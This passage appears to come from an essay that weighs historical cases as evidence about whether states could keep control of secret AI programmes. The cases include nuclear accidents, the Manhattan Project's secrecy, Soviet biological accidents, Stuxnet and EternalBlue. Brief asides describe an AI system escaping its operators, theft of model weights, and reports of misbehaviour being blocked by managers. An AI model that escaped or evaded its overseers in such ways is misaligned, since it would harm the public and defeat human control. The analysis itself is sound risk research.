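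The third death happened in a different part of the laboratory in December 1958, when Cecil Kelley switched on a stirrer in a tank that contained far more plutonium than it should have. The stirring changed the shape of the liquid enough to start a chain reaction, and Kelley died about 35 hours later. Los Alamos had learned from the first two deaths mainly about the kind of experiment that caused them.

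### Accidents with finished weapons

The Department of Defense has listed 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In one of the most alarming, on January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. Three of the eight crew died. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, much as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. A switch that the crew had left on "safe" stopped it from exploding.

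Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical parts, reviewed the accident in 1969. He wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe, and thought that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have closed it. The design worked in the sense that the switch stayed open, but a weapon with several safety devices should not have to depend on the last one.

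On January 21, 1968, a fire in the cabin of another B-52 forced the crew to bail out near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. One of them died. The plane, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed on the sea ice. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off, scattering plutonium over the ice but causing no nuclear explosion. The United States then stopped its routine flights of bombers carrying nuclear weapons.

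The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out another danger. If the plane had crashed into the base's missile-warning radar and one of its bombs had exploded, the accident would have looked very much like the start of a Soviet attack. The bomber was there to watch that radar so that, if it went silent, commanders could find out whether an attack or a technical fault was to blame, but in such a crash they would have lost the radar and the bomber at once.

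### False warnings

False alarms from their own warning systems also nearly misled states. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Within minutes, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations and found that none had detected any missiles. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. The following June, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused more false alarms.

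On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he didn't expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles and that he distrusted the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably confused the satellite's sensors.

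The claim that Petrov saved the world is probably exaggerated, because he had no authority to launch anything, and Pavel Podvig, a scholar of Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have retaliated on a satellite warning alone. In 1979 too, people had a second source of information and enough time to use it. These false alarms are therefore evidence that independent checks help, as well as that warning systems fail. An AI system that fed every sensor's data through the same software could make such checks less useful, because one fault might affect them all.

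### How safety devices work, and who resisted them

Nuclear weapons have to explode when there is a legitimate order and at no other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma. A device that makes an accident less likely can also make a weapon slower to use or less reliable in war, so soldiers and safety engineers often wanted different things.

In the earliest bombs, the crew could keep the nuclear core separate from the explosives until shortly before use. By the late 1950s the armed forces wanted weapons ready for immediate use, so designers began to seal the core permanently inside. A fire or a crash could then set off explosives that already surrounded the plutonium.

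One-point safety is meant to prevent a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off a weapon's conventional explosives. A nuclear explosion requires these explosives to squeeze the core evenly from all sides, so they have to go off at several points at almost exactly the same moment. An accident is likely to set them off at only one point. In a one-point safe design, this deforms the core or blows it apart before a large chain reaction can develop. American laboratories were testing for this by the mid-1950s, and in 1968 the Department of Defense set the modern standard. It requires that, if the explosives go off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of 4 pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million. The Thule crash and a 1966 crash at Palomares in Spain tested the principle in practice, when the conventional explosives in a total of six bombs went off without causing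 a nuclear explosion.

One-point safety does not help if an electrical fault fires all the detonators properly, which was the danger at Goldsboro. In the 1970s Sandia's engineers combined two kinds of parts to prevent this. A "strong link" blocks electricity from the detonators until it receives a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. A "weak link" is a part that the weapon needs to detonate but that fails early in a fire or crash, so it should disable the weapon before the strong link can give way. New bombs had this system from 1977, but the armed services were slow to pay for changes to old ones. In 1990 a panel for Congress, led by the physicist Sidney Drell, found that many weapons still lacked it.

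Coded locks, or permissive action links, are meant to stop people from using a nuclear weapon without permission. An important part of the arming circuit stays disconnected until someone enters the right code. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The idea gained support after members of Congress visited Europe in 1960 and saw American bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

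Many officers disliked coded locks on nuclear weapons, because a lost code or a broken lock could make a weapon useless in a war. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, resisted them for years. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that when the command had to accept a coded launch control on its Minuteman missiles, it set all the codes to zeros. The Air Force has denied this. American missile submarines had no coded locks throughout the Cold War.

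The locks and the one-point safety standard show that a state can make a dangerous technology much safer while competing with a rival. But engineers could design these devices because they understood exactly what a bomb has to do to explode. Nobody understands a large AI model that well. A coded lock would protect a model's weights from unauthorised users, but it would not stop the model from misbehaving when an authorised user ran it.

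### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to step in. Adding safety devices may not help much, because each device makes the system more complex.

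Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. The leaders of these organisations made safety a priority and paid for backup systems. They also let people on the spot act quickly, trained them constantly and learned from mistakes. The researchers' explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

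In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Sagan found many near misses that outsiders had never heard of. On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and sounded the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead. Pilots had started moving nuclear-armed fighters towards take-off when an officer stopped them.

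Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. Backup systems sometimes created new dangers, as the bomber at Thule did. Organisations also learned less than they should have, because officers had reason to hide their mistakes and commanders preferred to treat a near miss as proof that the system worked. La Porte objected that Sagan had misrepresented his group, which had described how some organisations achieved very good safety records but had never claimed that anyone could prevent every accident.

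The record moderately supports Sagan on how often things go wrong and how badly organisations learn from it. It shows much less clearly how likely a catastrophe was. Each near miss can count for either side, since something failed and something else stopped the failure from getting worse. The lack of an accidental detonation does not settle the question either. If the chance had been 3.6 per cent every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a one in twenty chance of getting through 81 years without one. The record therefore rules out a very high annual risk, but the risk could still have been higher than most people would tolerate.

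Sagan's finding about learning is the more relevant to a secret state project, because secrecy makes it easier to hide mistakes and harder for outsiders to point them out. Jones wrote his warning about the Goldsboro bomb eight years after the crash, and the public first read it in 2013.

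## Who made the decisions in nuclear programmes

Secrecy also kept many government leaders from knowing what their own country's nuclear programme was doing. Any resulting loss of control was institutional rather than technical. It happened less often than the secrecy might suggest, because presidents usually chose the arrangements that kept others uninformed.

### Hiding the project from Congress

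President Franklin Roosevelt approved the American bomb project in March 1942 in a short note, in which he demanded "absolute secrecy". The project's managers came to interpret this as an order to hide even its existence, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data*. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's main scientific adviser, warned him that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous", according to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011). Roosevelt agreed to use secret funds.

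At first, officials took money for the Manhattan Project from army accounts meant for other work. In 1944 they needed more and asked for $800 million, which the bill described only as "expediting production". The reporter Catie Edmondson said in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for.

By February 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress were losing patience. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote in a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that Representative Albert Engel was threatening to demand an investigation. The War Department had already turned away the Truman Committee, a Senate group first chaired by Harry Truman that investigated wartime waste. Patterson suggested showing Engel how much the project had spent on land, housing and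 roads, and letting four legislators of "outstanding discretion" look around.

Wellerstein writes that project leaders feared Congress because it could stop the work by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate, whereas Germany probably couldn't stop it even if it found out. Keeping the project secret from Germany therefore also removed a check that Congress would have had on it. But Roosevelt had chosen this arrangement, and a few congressional leaders had gone along with it. The president still controlled the project, even though Congress as a whole had lost control of the money.

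### What Truman knew

Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945, without telling his vice president, Truman, about the bomb. Truman's first full briefing came on April 25 and lasted at most 45 minutes, according to documents that Wellerstein published to accompany his 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, brought a 23-page report. Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers."

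Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman hardly made a decision to use the bomb. In a review, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026), Ross quotes him as saying that the project was "essentially self-sustaining" when Truman inherited it. Truman intervened only once before Hiroshima, to support the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, who wanted to spare the old capital, Kyoto. On July 25, 1945, Truman wrote in his diary that the bomb would hit "soldiers and sailors" and "not women and children". Unlike most scholars, Wellerstein thinks Truman believed this.

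The *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, which Groves drafted, told the air force to target cities and called for further bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff". An introduction to the order states that Truman approved it. But Wellerstein said in an interview, *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (Thomas, 2026), that he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the order.

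The U.S. Army's official history, by contrast, holds that Truman made the decision and that there was "never any doubt of that". An article in Not Even Past concludes that the documents show only that he did not stop a process that already had enormous momentum.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a decision. Truman knew that the military meant to use the bomb on Japan, and Stimson recorded that Truman was "highly delighted" with the timetable. By letting the plan go ahead, he consented to it. But if Wellerstein is right, Truman did not understand that the first target was a city or that a second bomb would follow within days, so he consented to much less than what happened. Wellerstein's case depends partly on gaps in the records, and he accepts that Truman must have had some conversations that nobody wrote down.

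On August 10, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported in a memo that a third bomb would be ready to drop about a week later. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote on the memo that the bomb was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, Truman told his cabinet that day that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing because he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people, including "all those kids". *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (Wellerstein, 2018) treats the memo as a record of Truman taking personal control of any further use of the bomb.

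Historians also disagree about Groves's part in this. The Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* credits him with recommending a delay in shipping the third bomb. Wellerstein thinks Groves claimed the credit later and at the time was doing all he could to have the bomb ready.

The August order is the best evidence of momentum, because without it the military would have gone on bombing under its existing orders. But the generals obeyed it at once, which is good evidence that the president could still stop the programme whenever he chose. A much older debate, over whether Truman mainly wanted to end the war or to intimidate the Soviet Union, concerns only human politics. According to *Historical inquiry and the public memory*, most historians now accept Barton Bernstein's view that intimidation was a "bonus". Secrecy could have weakened Truman's control whichever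 motive he had.

### Why work continued after Germany's defeat

Roosevelt approved uranium research in 1939 because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first (Department of Energy, 2010). By the end of 1944, American investigators had established that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work at Los Alamos became more urgent.

In September 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in writing that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". Officials had discussed and apparently rejected Germany as the first target as early as May 1943, but the scientists whom Makhijani interviewed had known nothing about this discussion. Many of them thought they were in a race with Germany while their superiors were already considering Japan as a target.

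Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he explains that he saw no reason to stay once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. His colleagues' most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

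The usual story of why Rotblat left the Manhattan Project may be a little too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports that the biographer Andrew Brown thinks the British pushed him out. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and the head of the British team wanted to avoid a quarrel with Groves over foreigners.

Curiosity and ambition also keep people working on doubtful projects in open laboratories, so they lend little support to the conditions premise. The security chief's order that Rotblat tell no one why he was leaving is more relevant. It meant that other scientists who had joined because of Germany never heard the argument for leaving from the one colleague who had acted on it.

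### Warnings that did not reach the president

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. They thought secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. They also opposed leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone", a phrase that a military censor later changed.

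Franck took the report to Washington on June 12, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). He left it with an assistant, and Stimson may never have seen it. Four days later, a panel of senior project scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

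Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start the research, then tried to reach Truman directly. Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the terms of surrender had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse, it asked him to consider the moral questions himself before deciding. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed the final version on July 17.

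Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it away. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. In early July, Groves had also written to Churchill's science adviser for information he could use against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

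The scientists addressed their objection to the one person with the authority to act on it, but the general whose plans they opposed decided when to forward it. This was a clear failure of institutional control. A secret AI project could have the same weakness if reports of a misbehaving system had to go through the manager whose schedule they threatened.

Even if Truman had seen the petition, it might not have changed anything. Stimson had already warned him in April 1945 that the bomb might completely destroy modern civilisation and that the American monopoly could not last. The physicist Niels Bohr had argued for openness in person to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, and had persuaded neither. The leaders had heard the general warning and gone ahead anyway. But Truman did not hear that dozens of the people building the bomb objected to using it without first offering Japan clear terms.

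### How the design reached Moscow

The project's security staff opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), but they missed the most damaging ones. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. In June 1945 he met a Soviet courier in Santa Fe and gave him a sketch and detailed description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the laboratory, had independently told Soviet agents about the design some months earlier. David Greenglass, a machinist there, supplied rough drawings of parts. Soviet scientists could check these reports against each other. Stalin had learned of the project before Truman did, and already knew about it when Truman hinted to him at Potsdam that he had a powerful new weapon.

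The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was essentially a copy of the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Some think it saved less, because a shortage of uranium would have delayed the bomb anyway. Franck and his colleagues had guessed that even without spies, other countries would need three or four years to catch up with the United States.

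*Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2013) notes that one of Groves's goals was to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. His security system hid the project from most of Congress but not from Stalin. Haste was part of the reason Stalin found out. In a 1946 letter that Wellerstein reproduces, Groves admitted that he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt" about their loyalty, because the project needed their skills or had no time to investigate them fully. He had relied on British vetting for Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

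The spies' sympathy for communism is a matter of human politics, but the hurry and the need for scarce experts came from the race itself and support the conditions premise. The theft also did less immediate harm than the theft of an AI model might, because Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computers to run it.

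### Civilian control and the Baruch Plan

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, was meant to correct the wartime arrangement. It gave the programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and set up a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. The military could have bombs only if the president ordered the commission to hand them over.

The act also kept much of the secrecy, by treating nearly all information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it. Secrecy continued to keep important facts from people at the top. Truman apparently had no formal briefing on the size of the stockpile until April 1947, when he learned how few bombs he had. The act also ended almost all nuclear cooperation with Britain, and Congress passed it without knowing that Roosevelt had secretly agreed with Churchill to continue that cooperation after the war. Senator Brien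 McMahon, the act's sponsor, later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed it in that form if he had seen the agreement.

Truman resisted giving the military custody of the bombs until the Korean War, when he transferred a small number. According to Ross's summary, Wellerstein sees the transfer as part of an unspoken bargain for military support when Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur. Truman made the concession knowingly and kept the sole right to order the bombs' use, so this too was ordinary politics.

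In June 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to represent the country, presented the plan at the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous operations, from uranium mines to plants that made bomb material, and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules could not veto their punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first, then work out controls. That December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

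Some historians blame Baruch for insisting on the veto rule and on a timetable that let America keep its bombs while others opened their mines and factories. Ross lists Baruch's appointment among Truman's "notable missteps". Others doubt that any version of the plan could have succeeded, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and would not have let inspectors roam the country. Secrecy and momentum explain little of the failure, since both governments broadly understood the choice. The main obstacle was that each wanted the other to take the first risk. This supports the conditions premise on rivalry, because distrust sustained a race that both sides had reason to fear.

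### Who could order a launch

Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, because a president who alone could order retaliation might be killed before giving the order. From the mid-1950s, American air defence forces could use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers without asking him first. By the end of 1959, a few senior commanders also had secret instructions that allowed them to retaliate if a nuclear attack left them unable to reach the president in time.

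Eisenhower worried that a commander might act too soon, and he wanted the wording to be strict. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the arrangement in place.

Daniel Ellsberg, who studied military command in the Pacific for RAND, later wrote that the commander there had passed his authority down to subordinate officers. If Ellsberg was right, Eisenhower's deliberate choice to delegate authority led to a loss of institutional control further down, because he had not chosen those officers and may not have known they had this power. Secrecy made the loss of control harder to notice, since few people outside the chain of command knew there were any instructions to check.

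The Soviet Union solved the same problem with Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which it put into service in 1985. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. It would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as shock waves, flashes and radiation, and check whether it could still communicate with the military command. If it detected explosions and the command was silent, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

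Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership reportedly rejected it. Most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with these officers, and accounts differ on how much freedom the crew would have. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on the system, argued that it made war less likely because leaders could wait when a warning looked doubtful, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they were dead. But the crew would rely on sensors in conditions nobody could fully test. And because Moscow kept it secret, the system could not deter an American attack.

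Leaders on both sides knowingly gave up some control in advance because they feared a rival's missiles would reach them within half an hour. This supports the conditions premise more directly than anything in the Manhattan Project, where the president could still stop the bombing with a single order.

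## Biological and cyber programmes, and how far history carries over

Unlike nuclear weapons, germs and some malicious software spread without anyone directing them, so an accident with either looks more like an AI system escaping from its operators than a nuclear accident does. Governments have run secret programmes in both fields and have sometimes lost control of what they made.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

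In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. People usually catch the disease through the skin from infected animals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Posters warned against eating uninspected meat, and police shot stray dogs. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated this explanation on a visit to the United States and said that 64 people had died.

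*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that the explanation was false, although several of the researchers had found it plausible in 1988. The team visited the city in 1992 and 1993. Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, the team reconstructed the cases from a list of families who had received compensation, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with survivors and relatives. They then worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April.

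Investigators could place 66 patients, and 60 of them had worked or lived in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long. It ran from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve classes at an army base inside the strip, starting on Monday, April 2. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records from the airport showed that the wind blew along this line for most of April 2 and hardly ever for the rest of the month. Bad meat could not have produced this pattern, and autopsies confirmed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

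Meselson and his colleagues listed 66 deaths, though witnesses put the toll at about 105 and one article put it as high as a thousand. Meselson's team calculated that the facility might have released anything from a few milligrams of spores to nearly a gram, but could not say what had gone wrong. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026), workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and the machines ran for several hours without a replacement.

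Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme's civilian arm, gave PBS Frontline a similar account. He added that if the wind had blown towards the city, hundreds of thousands might have died. That estimate is probably too high. At a ceramics factory in the path of the spores, 1 to 2 per cent of the workers fell ill. Even if people across Sverdlovsk had fallen ill at the same rate, there would have been 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and such a narrow cloud would have missed most of the city.

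The secrecy probably led to more deaths. Dhawan and colleagues report that senior officers learned of the accident but did not tell city officials or the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. By April 11, when a laboratory confirmed anthrax, at least 21 people had died. Victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, so a prompt warning would have given doctors time to treat many of them with antibiotics. The release was a technical accident, but hiding it from the ministry was also an institutional loss of control. In May 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, was quoted as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible.

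### Smallpox in Aralsk

Smallpox had appeared eight years earlier in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had not reported a case since 1961. Ten people caught the disease, and three of them, all unvaccinated, died. Health officials vaccinated nearly 50,000 residents in less than two weeks and stopped almost all traffic in and out of the city. The government did not tell the World Health Organization, although an international agreement required it to.

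*The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) contains the secret official report on the outbreak and an analysis by Alan Zelicoff, a physician. Zelicoff suspected that the outbreak was caused by a weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet military tested germs in the open air. The first patient was a young fisheries scientist on a research ship. The official report suggested that she had caught smallpox ashore at one of the ship's stops. When Zelicoff telephoned her in 2002, she told him that only men could leave the ship, and that she had fallen ill after getting home on August 11. Smallpox symptoms usually appear about 13 days after infection, which suggests that she was infected around July 30, when the ship was probably south of the island and therefore downwind.

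Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet chief sanitary physician, told a Russian newspaper in 2001 that the military had exploded 400 grams of a smallpox preparation on the island. He said the ship had come within 15 kilometres, although ships were supposed to stay at least 40 kilometres away. When he told Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, Andropov ordered him not to mention it again.

This evidence is circumstantial. It depends on a patient's memory of events 30 years earlier and on Burgasov, who wrongly said that all the patients had died and had also defended the story about bad meat in Sverdlovsk. The main alternative source is Afghanistan, where the disease was still common. No cases turned up in the Soviet republics along the way, but the Soviet government had hidden one outbreak and could have hidden others. Tucker and Zilinskas consider a weapons test the likely source, and the dates fit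 a test better than they fit the official account.

If they are right, the planners relied on distance and on outsiders obeying a rule whose purpose was secret. The first patient said local people knew enough to avoid the island, but the ship still went too close.

Other Soviet accidents stayed small. In 1937 a scientist caught plague in an experiment without knowing it, travelled to Moscow and infected two people. All three died, but health officials acted quickly and stopped the disease from spreading further. In 1988 a researcher died after pricking himself with a needle containing the Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola.

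### The influenza of 1977

The 1977 influenza epidemic reached much further. The virus first appeared in north-eastern China in May and spread around the world. It was fairly mild and mostly affected people aged 26 and under. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, about three-quarters of the total, fell ill within nine days.

Older people had some immunity to the 1977 H1N1 influenza virus because it was almost the same as strains from around 1950, which had died out by 1957. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared an important protein in the old and new viruses and found only four differences among its 566 amino acids. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so the virus had almost certainly been in a freezer for most of the time between 1950 and 1977.

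Scientists still disagree about how the virus got out. The World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, but it relied on statements from Soviet and Chinese laboratories that they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. Rozo and Gronvall think the most likely source was a vaccine trial. The virus appeared in three parts of China almost at once, which would be odd after a single laboratory accident. Many samples also grew poorly at high temperatures, a trait that researchers often give to viruses in live vaccines. A leading Chinese virologist, C. M. Chu, later told an American colleague that several thousand military recruits had been exposed to live virus in vaccine trials. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* gives either a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial as the most likely origin.

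The research probably began as a precaution. In early 1976 a different influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and the United States started a national vaccination programme. Other countries began their own research. The Fort Dix virus never spread widely, but Burke and Schleunes (2024) argue in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* that fear of a pandemic led scientists to thaw the old virus, which then caused one.

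There is little reason to think that the virus came from a weapons programme, so the epidemic is weak evidence about the effects of military rivalry. It is more relevant to research meant to protect people. A government could lose control of a powerful AI system that it built to study how to defend against other countries' systems.

### Stuxnet

A worm is a computer program that copies itself from one machine to another. In June 2010 a security company in Belarus found a worm, later named Stuxnet, that changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while showing operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged making it.

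By September 2010 the Stuxnet worm had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that a programming error had let it leave Natanz on an engineer's computer. President Barack Obama asked whether to stop the operation, then decided to continue. The security company Symantec later traced infections to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that the worm may instead have spread from companies its makers had infected to reach Natanz.

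In either case, Stuxnet spread further than its makers needed, and they could not recall it. But it did almost no physical damage outside Natanz, because it interfered only with machinery set up like the equipment there. The oil company Chevron found it on its network and reported no harm. Its makers had programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012. They lost control of where it went but kept most of their control over what it did, and the president learned of the problem soon enough to decide what to do. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, this was only a deviation. The case is fairly encouraging for state programmes, except that anyone who found a copy of Stuxnet could study how it worked.

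### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The National Security Agency lost control of EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. After learning that someone had stolen the tool, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got it.

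Two other states soon used it. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. Britain's National Health Service had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. A British researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address he had found in the code, before he realised what this would do.

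In June, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue, along with other tools, in an attack on Ukraine called NotPetya. It looked like another demand for payment but destroyed data. It soon spread to multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk, which put its losses at up to $300 million. It also hit companies in Russia, including the state-controlled oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

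The American government's loss of control was institutional, as it would be if a foreign service stole an AI model. The NSA could not get the tool back and could only help Microsoft make it less useful. Many victims had not installed the fix, so the agency was not solely to blame for the damage. But it had kept the flaw secret for the advantage, which left everyone less time to prepare.

With NotPetya, Russia chose a weapon that spread by itself and did not, or could not, confine it to Ukraine. Russia may not have cared much about victims elsewhere, but it had no obvious reason to damage its own oil company.

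### A programme that stopped

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. It had been developing them since the Second World War and had a stockpile ready for use. Nixon said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. Future work would be limited to defence, such as vaccines. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), required officials to replace the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" with "Biological Research Program".

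Nixon's public reason is close to the critics' case against racing to superintelligence, but he had others. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, so commanders did not consider them very useful. They were also cheap, and a rich country had little to gain from showing poorer ones how to make weapons of mass destruction. Scientists, including Matthew Meselson, had urged the White House to give up biological weapons.

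In 1970 Nixon extended his ban on biological weapons to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Five years later a Senate investigation found that, despite the order, a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. This was a small institutional loss of control inside a programme that was shutting down.

The Soviet Union did not follow the American example. Soon after it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, its leaders secretly ordered a large expansion of their programme, which employed about 60,000 people by the late 1980s, according to Tucker and Zilinskas. The treaty had no effective way to check that countries were complying. American intelligence had no firm evidence of an offensive Soviet programme in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, and apparently did not learn of its work on smallpox until 1989, when a Soviet scientist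 defected to Britain.

The case is good evidence that a state can abandon a weapon it thinks it might be unable to control, even during a fierce rivalry. But the United States thought it could do without biological weapons, and someone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive would expect leaders to find it much harder to renounce. Soviet cheating also did the United States little military harm, because nuclear weapons still protected it. If biological weapons had been decisive, the cheating could have been disastrous, as Aschenbrenner fears it would be under an AI treaty. However, the huge data centres that train AI models are harder to hide than a secret laboratory, so inspectors enforcing an AI treaty might have a better chance of catching a cheat.

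### AI programmes that fell short

Two earlier government AI programmes were also part of an international rivalry, and neither produced anything that could have escaped. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, which brought researchers from competing companies into a new institute. They were to build computers that could reason, draw on large stores of knowledge and understand ordinary language. These computers would run programs written as statements of logic on many processors at once.

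The project cost about $400 million over ten years. It produced working machines and trained many researchers, but the machines never came close to the original goals. Ordinary computers became faster and cheaper so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones. The ministry gave the software away when the main project ended in 1992.

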